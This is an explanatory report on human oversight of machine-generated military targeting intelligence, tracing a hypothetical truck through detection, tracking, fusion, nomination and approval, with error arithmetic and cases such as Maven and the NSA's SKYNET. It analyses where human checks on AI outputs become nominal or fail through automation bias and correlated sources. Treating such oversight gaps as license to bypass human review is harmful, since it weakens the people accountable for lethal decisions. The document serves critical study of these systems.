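# Human Oversight of Machine-Generated Targeting Intelligence

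## What is machine-generated targeting intelligence, and where do people check it?

Machine-generated targeting intelligence is information that software produces from sensor data and records, which armed forces use to find, identify, locate and assess people, vehicles or places as possible military targets. It ranges from a box around a truck in a frame of drone video to a list of buildings with coordinates. The software is usually an AI decision-support system, which offers detections, assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject.

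Armed forces turned to such software because they collect far more data than their analysts can look at. The chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, a commercial satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide to the main US targeting platform from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Military drones and satellites collect much more than Maxar does.

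According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), the US military used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That may well be true of the order to fire, but the order comes near the end of a long process in which people make or skip many smaller judgements.

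### One truck, from sensor to nomination

Suppose a flatbed truck is parked beside a warehouse with a long load under a tarpaulin. The load may be a rocket launcher or drainpipe.

A drone or satellite records the truck only if somebody has arranged for it to cover that area. Planners choose areas to watch in advance, software can help steer one sensor towards something another has detected, and a person can change the plan. The truck takes up very little of the resulting image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, told The Cipher Brief that an object of interest fills about 0.02% of the view from space. A traveller's face at an automated passport gate fills about 80%. In a 16-million-pixel image, 0.02% is 3,200 pixels, or a square about 57 pixels on a side.

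A computer-vision model, already trained on other data, then searches the image, a step engineers call inference. It produces detections, which are predictions that an object of a given kind is present at a given place and time. The Maven system shows a possible target inside a yellow box on the user's screen, and the user can check the label. This is the first chance for a person to catch the model's mistakes. Reviewers can reject a box that should not be there, but they are less likely to notice a real launcher that the model missed, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look for it.

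When the truck drives off, software links successive detections into a track, a series that it attributes to the same moving vehicle. It has to maintain the track when the truck passes under trees or parks among other trucks. It may also fuse the track with other data, such as a radio intercept from the same street, a radar return or an old report about the warehouse. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. This automation saves labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, said that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it. Analysts can still split a track in two, remove a link to the wrong record or ask for another sensor, but only if they know the software made a link there.

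The next step is the nomination, the proposal to treat the truck as a target. An analyst may make it, but software may also do much of the work. In a demonstration that Lyngaas describes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer showed Maven identifying potential targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA told Manson that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them across time. So a nomination can begin with a pattern that no analyst had noticed, and the person who reviews it has to trace it back to the evidence.

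That evidence belongs in an electronic target folder. In an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder explains, with cited sources, why a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) sets the standards for this work, with basic, intermediate and advanced stages of target development. The Joint Chiefs warned in the same manual that a failure of diligence here can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions", a passage Aftergood (2016) highlighted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

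### Vetting, validation and positive identification

US practice separates three checks that outsiders tend to treat as one. The definitions here come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an unclassified edition of US doctrine that commanders are to follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise.

Vetting assesses the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, such as whether the images, the intercept and the warehouse report really show a launcher. Intelligence agencies do this work, including the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NGA. Under the doctrine, vetting is optional. The commander starts it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because doing so would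 strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. The agencies clarify the risk and the uncertainty, but the commander keeps the authority to strike even if their answer is unfavourable. The 2016 standards also define a timeframe for "expedited" vetting.

That kind of triage is sensible when analysts are scarce, but it depends on someone recognising which targets are at high risk of mischaracterisation. A truck that a model has mislabelled with high confidence may not look high-risk.

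In validation, a target validation board or similar body assesses whether attacking each candidate target would serve the commander's objectives and guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if restrictions apply to striking them, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs describe validation as following vetting, but vetting is optional, so the board presumably judges an unvetted target from its folder alone. If the folder misidentifies a truck carrying drainpipe as a launcher, the board could apply its criteria correctly and still approve the truck as a target.

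Positive identification means establishing what an object is by observing and analysing its characteristics. Someone may recognise it by eye, detect its electronic emissions, query it with equipment that distinguishes friend from foe, or use another physical technique. Whitworth, who had worked in targeting for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for several overlapping sources for an identification. Overlapping sources provide less support if they are not independent. If an analyst links an intercept to a truck because a model has already labelled the truck a launcher, the intercept adds little evidence that the label is correct.

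### Approval, strike and assessment

The proposal to strike the truck now goes to the commander, or whoever holds the delegated authority. Maven's software can also propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then send the order from the same screen. Trained staff normally estimate the likely harm to civilians. If a strike might kill or injure civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow commanders to decide by a mechanical or numerical process alone. The commander can refuse, wait, or ask for another look at the truck.

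After the strike, sensors watch the site and staff assess the result. They first confirm that the weapon hit and make an initial estimate of the damage. Later, they assess the damage more fully, judge how well the munition performed, assess collateral damage and recommend whether to strike again. None of these steps separately checks whether the truck was what the folder claimed, although the collateral damage assessment may reveal it. This omission matters for the software as well as for the victims, because unless somebody establishes what the truck was, nobody can count the wrong detections that led to strikes or retrain the model on them.

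### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The truck receives more or fewer of these checks depending largely on when somebody finds it. In deliberate targeting, staffs know a target exists and plan the action in advance, either for a set time or for whenever the target turns up. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staffs identified too late, or did not select in time, to include in the current plan, which usually covers 24 hours. Some of these are already on a target list, while others are unexpected. The warehouse would normally be a deliberate target, and the truck is more likely to be a dynamic one.

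Dynamic targeting runs through six steps, which may overlap:

1. Find: sensors detect something, and staff decide whether to pursue it, pass it to deliberate targeting, keep examining it or discard it.
2. Fix: sensors confirm its identity and precise location. Positive identification happens here.
3. Track: sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, staff will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find.
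4. Target: staff validate the target, resolve any restrictions, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
5. Engage: the force strikes.
6. Assess: staff make a first judgement of the result.

This sequence has no separate vetting step, so most of the fact-checking has to happen during the fix. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standards of diligence as in deliberate targeting, but they accept that a dynamic target may go forward with less detail. They also note that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out all six steps. In that case, only the crew and whoever approves the shot look at the truck, where several offices might otherwise have done so.

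Planned targets pass through the same steps on the day of the strike to confirm or cancel earlier decisions. Staff are supposed to ask whether the target still serves the plan and whether its location is still accurate. If much time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get a chance to raise their concerns again.

### Which step is the human in the loop of?

Public discussion of human control mostly uses three phrases. With a human *in* the loop, the process stops until a person acts. With a human *on* the loop, it continues unless a person intervenes. With a human *out* of the loop, it runs to completion with no person able to intervene.

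People often apply these phrases to a whole system, and that is where the trouble starts, because the answer can change from one step to the next. Here is one way in which a force might handle the truck (the arrangement is invented, but nothing in it is exotic):

| Step | What happens | Human's position |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model labels the truck a launcher, and its output goes straight to the tracking software | Out of the loop |
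| Tracking and fusion | Software links the truck to an intercept, and an analyst can undo the link | On the loop |
| Nomination | Software adds the truck to a queue unless an analyst removes it | On the loop |
| Validation | A board must agree before the truck goes any further | In the loop |
| Strike approval | A commander must give the order | In the loop |

The force could truthfully call this a process with a human in the loop, because the board and the commander both had to act. But both were deciding what to do about a launcher, and nobody had to check that it existed. When an official promises human control, it is useful to ask which step the promise covers and what the person at that step has to look at. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar worry, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI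 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

None of this requires an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system gives its output to people, and force follows only if they act on it. The same detection model could be used in either, so the difference lies in what its output triggers. This difference matters because a person who can refuse may do so. But if the person accepts everything, a strike follows from a detection about as surely as it would with an autonomous weapon, only later and with a person's sign-off. Lyngaas notes that the law places no explicit limits on where in the chain a force may use AI, beyond making commanders responsible for lethal decisions.

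### Words for error

A false alarm is a detection of something that is not there, such as when the model identifies a drainpipe as a launcher. A miss is a real launcher that the model fails to detect. Precision is the share of the system's positive identifications that are correct. The base rate is the share of all observed objects that are what the system is meant to detect.

The last two are easy to confuse with accuracy in general, and an example with made-up numbers shows why they need separate names. Suppose a model examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 carry launchers, a base rate of one in a thousand. It detects 90 of the launchers and raises false alarms on one percent of the other 99,900 vehicles, or 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 detections are correct, a precision of about 8 percent, though most people would call it a good detector. A reviewer who confirmed every detection would be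 wrong roughly eleven times in twelve.

Published measures of AI progress do not always cover precision. When asked about the NGA's progress with AI, Whitworth said the best gauge of a year's progress was how quickly the agency ran inference, and he reported that this delay had improved by 80 percent in one year. He added that the agency was also looking for ways to raise its confidence in identifications, but his figure was for speed, and a model can become much faster with no change in its precision.

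People can miss these machine errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer with this bias lets false alarms through, and may also take an empty screen as proof that there is nothing to find. The case for keeping people in the chain depends on whether the person at each step can find an error and stop it.

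## How do machines turn sensor data into a proposed target, and where do errors enter?

Before anyone proposes to strike a truck, software has detected it, tracked it and fused the track with other records. Another program may have inferred what the driver is doing from movements and contacts. Each program takes earlier output as its input. If a detector labels a load of drainpipe under a tarpaulin as a "launcher", the fusion software receives a launcher with coordinates and no indication that the load was covered.

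### Detecting the truck

Most current detectors are neural networks. Engineers train them on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled each one. Given a new image, the network outputs boxes, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is higher when the pixels look more like the training examples for that label. The software drops every box that scores below a threshold and shows the reviewer the rest.

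Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a higher one reduces false alarms but increases misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 vehicles, the model found 90 of the 100 launchers and raised 999 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it might find only 70 launchers but raise false alarms on just 0.1 percent of the other vehicles, or about 100. Precision would rise from 8 to 41 percent, but the model would miss 30 launchers instead of 10.

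The right setting depends on the use. Staff who want warning of an attack may accept 999 false alarms to avoid missing 20 more launchers, but staff who are choosing what to bomb should worry more about false alarms like the drainpipe. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the agency's AI work, Maven's detections feed multiple other platforms, so a threshold that suits one use may be applied to another.

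A detector also has to put the box in the right place. Ultralytics' *Performance Metrics Deep Dive*, a guide to the company's YOLO detection models, treats both identifying and localising an object as part of a model's performance. The usual measure of location accuracy divides the area shared by the model's box and a human-drawn box by the total area the two cover. Many tests count a detection as correct once this ratio reaches 0.5. A box 57 pixels wide, about the size of an object of interest in a 16-million-pixel satellite image, can sit 19 pixels to one side of the true position and still pass. An error of that size would still let an analyst know where to look, but it may be too large for a weapon's coordinates.

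Errors also cluster in conditions missing from the training images. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, describes the automatic target recognition of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle, with results that changed with weather, lighting and terrain. She considers today's computer vision mature and credits recent models with generalising across sensors and environments from fewer labelled images. But these models still learn from examples. If those came mostly from dry, open country, snow on the truck bed or shade from a row of palms can move a score across the threshold in either direction.

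Training images of military vehicles are hard to get. Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity*, blame secrecy and the cost of collection, and propose adding computer-generated images to the training data. Synthetic images can show a launcher from every angle and in any light, but a network may learn quirks of the rendering that real photographs lack. Training also needs negative examples, which are pictures of things that resemble the target, such as trucks carrying pipe. Pierson says these often matter as much as the positive ones. She adds that classification rules routinely keep developers from the imagery they need to retrain a model after an enemy changes its equipment or camouflage, and that approval processes prevent models from being updated after purchase.

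Pierson's case for maturity rests mainly on spotting change across wide areas and following objects over time. For that work, knowing that something is a tank or a truck is often enough. Targeting requires finer distinctions, and her example is telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, a related Russian design. These distinctions need labels that are scarce and go out of date fastest. A model can therefore be good enough to direct an analyst's attention but still too coarse to identify a target.

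### How accurate are military detectors?

Few accuracy figures are public, and most are old. In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first product to the Middle East, an algorithm for video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a news report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. But the special operators who received Maven's models in Somalia that year found them useless at first and only later got some help from them in detecting people and vehicles, according to Lawfare's account of Katrina Manson's history of the project.

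The latest public figures comparing Maven with human analysts appear to come from Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg. In tests, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent. These figures are more informative than a developer's claim because they came from a unit that used the system. But they are more than two years old, and models in this field improve within months, so they are poor evidence of what Maven can do now.

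The NGA has since said that Maven's computer-vision models have improved to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. It gave no error rates or test conditions and did not describe the people the models were compared with. CSIS notes that the NGA was itself responsible for producing the models. The claim may well be true of some objects in some imagery, but nobody can use it to work out how many of the boxes on a reviewer's screen are wrong.

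Officials tend to quote speed and volume. Whitworth said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* that analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with Maven's help. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, he said that Maven's military user base had quadrupled in a year and credited the 80 percent cut in detection delays to both better models and more computing power. But analysts can get through more imagery either because a model has become more accurate or because it filters out more of the imagery before they see it, and throughput figures don't show which.

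Better measurements probably exist inside the government. In August 2024, the NGA announced a pilot scheme for accrediting computer-vision models, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). MeriTalk reports that the NGA has since accredited two, one of them from Maven, using formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document that normally sets out a model's intended use and test results. Figures from such a card would be far more useful than a single accuracy percentage if they gave misses and false alarms separately for imagery from the region where the force is fighting.

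Investigators outside the government have had to work from the results of strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. *Maven's dawn*, a companion version for the monitoring group Airwars, focuses on early use in Somalia. Shabibi's finding is some reason to doubt the advocates' claims, but it does not measure the detector's accuracy, because civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes a force carries out, where it strikes, and what other intelligence it uses.

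### Following it through traffic

A detector has no memory. It finds a truck in one frame and a truck in the next, and a tracker must work out whether they are the same. Designs vary, but a textbook tracker repeats four operations:

1. Predict. From the last position and speed, it calculates where the truck should be now. A truck doing 15 metres a second should be 15 metres further on after one second, give or take a margin for braking and turning.
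2. Match. It compares the new detections with the prediction, ignores those outside the margin, and assigns the best fit to the track. It may compare colour and shape as well as position.
3. Update. It moves the track to a weighted average of the predicted and detected positions.
4. Keep or drop. If nothing matches, it carries the track forward on prediction alone for a while and then deletes it.

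In the update step, a common method called the Kalman filter gives the new detection a weight of P / (P + R), where P is the variance (the squared standard error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the detection. If the standard error is 6 metres for the prediction and 3 metres for the detection, the detection gets a weight of 36 / (36 + 9), or 80 percent.

When the truck drives under trees, the tracker gets no detections, so its prediction of the truck's position grows less certain with each frame, and the software accepts matches over a wider area. When two trucks emerge, both may be inside that area. If the tracker finds no match, the track breaks and an analyst can see the gap. But if it picks the wrong truck, such as a delivery truck, the track continues without interruption, and that truck inherits the label "launcher" and anything else attached to the track.

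Small error rates add up over a long track. Suppose a track has a 0.98 probability of staying on the same vehicle through each ambiguous crossing, independently of the others. The chance that it does so through 20 crossings is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so about one track in three has switched vehicles at least once. By the 35th crossing, a switch is more likely than not. To keep 95 percent of tracks intact over 20 crossings, the tracker would have to get each one right 99.7 percent of the time. A later switch can return a track to its original vehicle, but that will be rare in city traffic, where the other vehicle at each crossing is usually a new one.

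So the length of a track is a poor guide to its reliability. A two-hour track has had many more chances to go wrong than a two-minute one, although it may look like stronger evidence if it links the truck to a known weapons store.

### Attaching other records to it

Fusion begins with another matching problem. Suppose an intercept places a radio within 200 metres of the warehouse at 10:40, and the track puts the truck there a minute later. If the truck was the only vehicle in that circle, linking the two is reasonable, though the radio could still have been inside a building. If 40 vehicles were there and the radio is known to have been in one of them, location alone gives each a probability of 2.5 percent. Some software keeps several possible links open until more data arrive. Software that has to choose one may attach the intercept to the nearest vehicle. If that is the truck, its record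 from then on includes an enemy radio call.

The software must also weight each source. For two independent estimates of the same quantity, the standard rule weights each by one over its variance. A video fix with an error of 10 metres gets 100 times the weight of a radio fix with an error of 100 metres, so the combined position is very close to the video fix. The rule is sound if the stated errors are right. But precise coordinates can make a database entry look more reliable than it is. An entry can locate a building to the nearest metre while giving an outdated description of its use, like the stale record behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

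Counting one source twice causes a less obvious error. If software averages two position fixes, each accurate to 10 metres, and treats them as independent, it reports a combined error of 7.1 metres. But if the second fix is a copy of the first, the true error is still 10 metres. Copies are seldom easy to recognise in intelligence work, where one agency can report an informant's claim, another can summarise the report, and a database can store the summary under a new date. A system that draws on 179 data sources, as one version of Maven did in 2024, has many opportunities to count such copies as independent reports. Finding the duplication requires provenance, the record of where each item came from, how old it is and how others processed it.

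Newer models may make provenance harder to establish. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the NGA was running at least three tests of multimodal models, which handle text and images together, and that he expected them to make positive identification faster and more complete. That could help an analyst comparing a written report with a picture. But if one model processes both to produce an answer, the report and the picture no longer provide two separate checks, and the answer might not show which source it relied on.

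### Inferring what the driver is doing

Analysts call a record of someone's regular movements, contacts and habits a pattern of life. Software can use it in two main ways. It can build a baseline for a place and flag departures from it. Whitworth's examples in Defense One were an enemy truck in an unexpected place and a weapons facility that suddenly becomes very busy. Or it can start from known members of a group and search for others who move and communicate like them. Both methods find behaviour, but somebody still has to establish what it means, because an unusual number of vehicles at a house may be there for a wedding.

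The United States has struck people on this kind of evidence. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* describes "signature" strikes as those a force carries out because of a suspicious pattern of behaviour. Reprieve, a human rights organisation that opposes the US drone programme, told the UK Parliament that algorithmic profiling may determine whether someone becomes a target. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who called whom, when and where, but not what they said.

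Low base rates make such inference hard even with a good classifier. As an illustration, take a population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to an armed group. The classifier finds 80 percent of the members and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of everyone else:

- It flags 800 members.
- It flags 0.5 percent of 999,000 other people, which is 4,995.
- Precision is 800 / 5,795, or about 14 percent.

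About six out of seven people on the list do not belong to the group. The list would still be an efficient way to choose whom to investigate, because the classifier raised the share of members from one in a thousand to about one in seven, but it is far too inaccurate for choosing whom to kill. The same arithmetic applies to Lavender, the Israeli system that scored residents of Gaza.

A second source with the same error rates, if independent of the first, would also flag 80 percent of the 800 members (640) and 0.5 percent of the 4,995 others (about 25). If the list includes only people whom both sources flag, its precision is 640 / 665, or about 96 percent, but it now misses 360 of the 1,000 members.

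If the second source repeats the first, it confirms all 5,795 names and precision stays at 14 percent. Partial overlap gives a precision in between, which can still be low. Suppose both sources flag people who travel often, and the second therefore confirms half of the first one's false alarms along with 640 members. Precision is then about 20 percent. In all these cases a reviewer would see two sources that agree. Software that assumes the sources are independent would report 96 percent confidence, and someone could act on that figure when the true one was 14 percent.

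### SKYNET

NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked to journalists, shows how US intelligence analysts built and tested a classifier of this kind. The analysts asked whether they could start from a handful of al-Qaeda couriers' phones and find others that behaved similarly. They scanned about 55 million "selectors" (here, identifiers of mobile phones and their SIM cards) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

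The method used 80 features of each phone's travel and calling behaviour. A second NSA briefing lists the sort of behaviour the wider program looked for:

- trips from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back
- phones that only received calls
- frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets
- overnight trips and visits to airports

The analysts had seven known couriers for the test. They trained the classifier to distinguish six of them from other Pakistanis, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this with each courier held out in turn. They assumed that phones drawn at random belonged to nobody of interest.

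Their first classifier, which measured each phone's distance from the average of the known couriers' features, did badly. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Finally, they added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. They compared false alarm rates at the threshold where each classifier missed half of the couriers. The third column below is each rate multiplied by all 55 million phones, and the fourth counts phones that the NSA had already "tasked", or put under surveillance.

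| Classifier | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million | Tasked phones in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from average, all features | 20% | 11,000,000 | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Precision, the share of flagged people who were couriers, depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knew. If there were 100, the best version would find 50 of them but also wrongly flag 4,400 other people, even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.008 percent. Its precision would be about 1 percent.

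The test was also tiny. It included only seven couriers, so half of them is three or four people. If a classifier finds three of seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 82 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The 0.008 percent, measured on 100,000 phones, corresponds to eight false alarms. Another of the NSA analysts' measures, which reflects how high the couriers ranked, got slightly worse when they added the new examples. The analysts had selected those examples partly for suspicious-looking travel, so they may in effect have trained the classifier to reproduce their own idea of what suspicious travel looks like.

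The scores did carry information. A random list of 500 phones would have contained, on average, 0.64 that were already under surveillance, and the best classifier's list contained 21. The analysts called the results preliminary but thought they were on the right track. However, the NSA had those phones under surveillance because somebody already suspected their users, so the overlap is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with confirmed targets would be.

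Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, SKYNET gave its highest score to one that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide reporting this result called him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, both of which he denied when The Intercept (2015) asked him. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. A journalist who covers al-Qaeda has to travel to the places its couriers go and speak to people they know, so phone records alone may not distinguish the journalist from a courier. The slide also gave him a watch-list number, which suggests, as The Intercept points out, that the government had labelled him before SKYNET scored him. An analyst could easily have treated the label and the score as independent evidence, even though both may have come from the same contacts.

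Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) relayed an Ars Technica report in which Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made two objections. He said that the model had very few known terrorists to learn from, and that its results were worthless if the NSA had tested it on the same records used to train it. His first objection holds, but the second does not seem to apply, because the slides describe holding each courier out of the training data before testing.

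The larger dispute was over how the NSA used SKYNET's results. Applying the 0.18 percent rate to 55 million phones gives the figure of 99,000 mislabelled people that appeared in the coverage, but mislabelling a phone does not by itself lead to a strike. Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how SKYNET informed targeting decisions, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, which suggested that such analysis was more likely one source among several. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* noted that the NSA might since have refined or abandoned the method. The NSA briefing on travel analysis included a "human in the loop" to evaluate the reports and set priorities. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results.

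None of these accounts traces a strike to a SKYNET score, and the claim that the program picked people to kill remains unproven. Analysis of phone metadata has also led to the right person. The CIA used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to bin Laden. In the more modest use, an analyst later in the process may see "matches courier profile" beside an informant's tip and give it more weight than a 1 percent precision would justify. The briefing told analysts to look at a suspicious phone's common contacts and meeting places, then repeat the procedure with the phones they found. This could spread the mistake, because if the first phone belongs to a journalist, the next round starts with his sources, driver and colleagues.

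### Sending the sensor back

Detections also influence where sensors look next, a practice called "tipping and cueing". Pierson describes a container ship that showed signs of suspicious activity, after which an automated engine kept it under continuous watch. The NGA sends tip-offs from its software to other systems and to the people who manage collection, and it plans a service that will continuously offer those managers options for pointing satellites. The managers will still choose, but from options selected by software.

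A second look is often the right response to doubt. Another angle, or radar instead of a camera, might show that the load under a tarpaulin is pipe. But repeated looks at one place can also produce false evidence. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on one percent of its looks at an innocent warehouse. Over 100 independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If a force keeps the alarms but discards the looks that found nothing, it will gradually accumulate apparent evidence against almost any building it watches for long enough.

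In practice, a detector's errors are correlated across passes, which can be worse than if they were independent. If an unusual roof triggers the detector once, it will probably do so on every pass in similar light. After a dozen such passes, the file will probably contain a dozen consistent detections, which may give an analyst little more information than the first one did.

While a sensor is pointed at one place, it collects no data on others. A street that no drone has flown over produces no detections, so it will seem quiet on a map of detections. If engineers then retrain the model on what it found, the training data will contain many images of the places it already marked as suspicious and few of the places it skipped. Pointing sensors at some randomly chosen places is a partial safeguard, but it uses flying hours that commanders may be reluctant to give up in a war.

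### What the image shows and what the score hides

A person who looks at the picture can catch some of these errors. Others leave no trace in it.

| Claim about the truck | What imagery may settle | What imagery leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It carries a launcher | Size, shape and shadow, if the load is visible | The detector's threshold, and whether its training images included covered pipe |
| It is the truck from this morning | Colour, damage and load, if the video is continuous | How close the tracker came to choosing another vehicle |
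| The radio call came from it | Very little, perhaps an antenna | The intercept's margin of error and the number of other vehicles inside it |
| Its driver behaves like a courier | Where the truck went | Which features raised the score, and how common they are among innocent drivers |
| The warehouse is unusually busy | Activity in the frames somebody collected | How many other looks found nothing |

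This makes the early steps easier to review, in principle, than the later ones. A reviewer can check a disputed box by looking at the pixels, but checking a disputed courier score requires the phone records, the comparison cases, the base rate and probably a statistician's help.

A detection score can mislead even someone who has the picture, because 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if the model is calibrated for the mix of objects it is viewing. Engineers call a model calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. Suppose engineers calibrated the launcher detector on test images in which half of the vehicles were launchers. A launcher is then nine times as likely as another vehicle to produce pixels that score 0.9. On a road where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, the same pixels give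 odds of 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1 percent.

Pierson finds that US intelligence organisations have little doctrine for handling confidence scores, or for how machine error carries into finished intelligence. She counts this as one barrier to wider adoption, because agencies without such rules fall back on manual review. Their caution seems reasonable for now. A reviewer looking at the truck on that road would see the same long load under a tarpaulin and the same score of 0.9 as in the test, and would need to know how rare launchers were there to realise that the truck was almost certainly carrying something else.

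## What does the reviewer see?

The reviewer who has to judge the truck starts with what the software displays. The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, but most public knowledge of it comes from Palantir, the data company that builds it, from officials who promote it, and from a few reporters and researchers. CSIS drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents for its guide. Maven may therefore have features that no public account mentions.

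### From drone video to a permanent programme

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to helping the Pentagon, and Palantir took over the work (Defense One, 2026). In 2022 the Biden administration divided the programme. The NGA got the imagery work, including the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System and managed its text functions.

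In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that the Smart System would become a programme of record, meaning it would be formally approved and have its own place in the budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the memo, gives the end of September as the expected date. Feinberg also moved oversight from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir. No public announcement seems to confirm that the system became a programme of record on time. It was already hard to remove because every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

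The programme also changed who does the reviewing. Cukor, its first chief, was an intelligence officer who resented the separation between intelligence staff and the people who run operations. The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to operators, and that the Smart System does this. This is faster, but an artillery officer looking at a yellow box may lack the years of practice an imagery analyst can have in recognising launchers from above.

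### Two systems called Maven

"Maven" can mean the models that produce detections or the platform that displays them. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) describes NGA Maven as a tool for analysing imagery and the Maven Smart System as Palantir's package for analysing all sources together. The Smart System takes in NGA Maven's detections as one of many feeds, and can also take in detections from other companies' models.

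A reviewer sees one truck with one record, so they may not be able to tell which of these systems caused an error. If the box around the truck has the wrong label, the fault probably lies in a detection model and its training images. If the label is right but the truck's record includes somebody else's radio call, the platform may have joined the data incorrectly.

Official claims also need to be sorted by the kind of output they cover. The NGA's claim that its models match human performance is not evidence of the quality of the written summaries or ranked options that the Smart System may present alongside the models' detections.

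### From the map to the strike order

The user begins with a map. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepts, documents and several kinds of radar, including synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images at night and through cloud. Analysts used to consult these on separate systems, and sometimes on paper printouts from terminals in different places. The Smart System also includes social media posts and readiness reports from friendly units. Users can choose which datasets to display and write their own tools for the system. Two people reviewing the truck may therefore have different datasets displayed, and the second may not know which ones the first looked at.

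The map has yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The blue outlines depend on a list that people maintain, so if a clinic opened last month and nobody added it, the map will show an ordinary building.

Next, the user accepts or corrects the label. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward, and argues that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It supports the claim about speed with productivity figures but gives no measurement of rigour or judgement.

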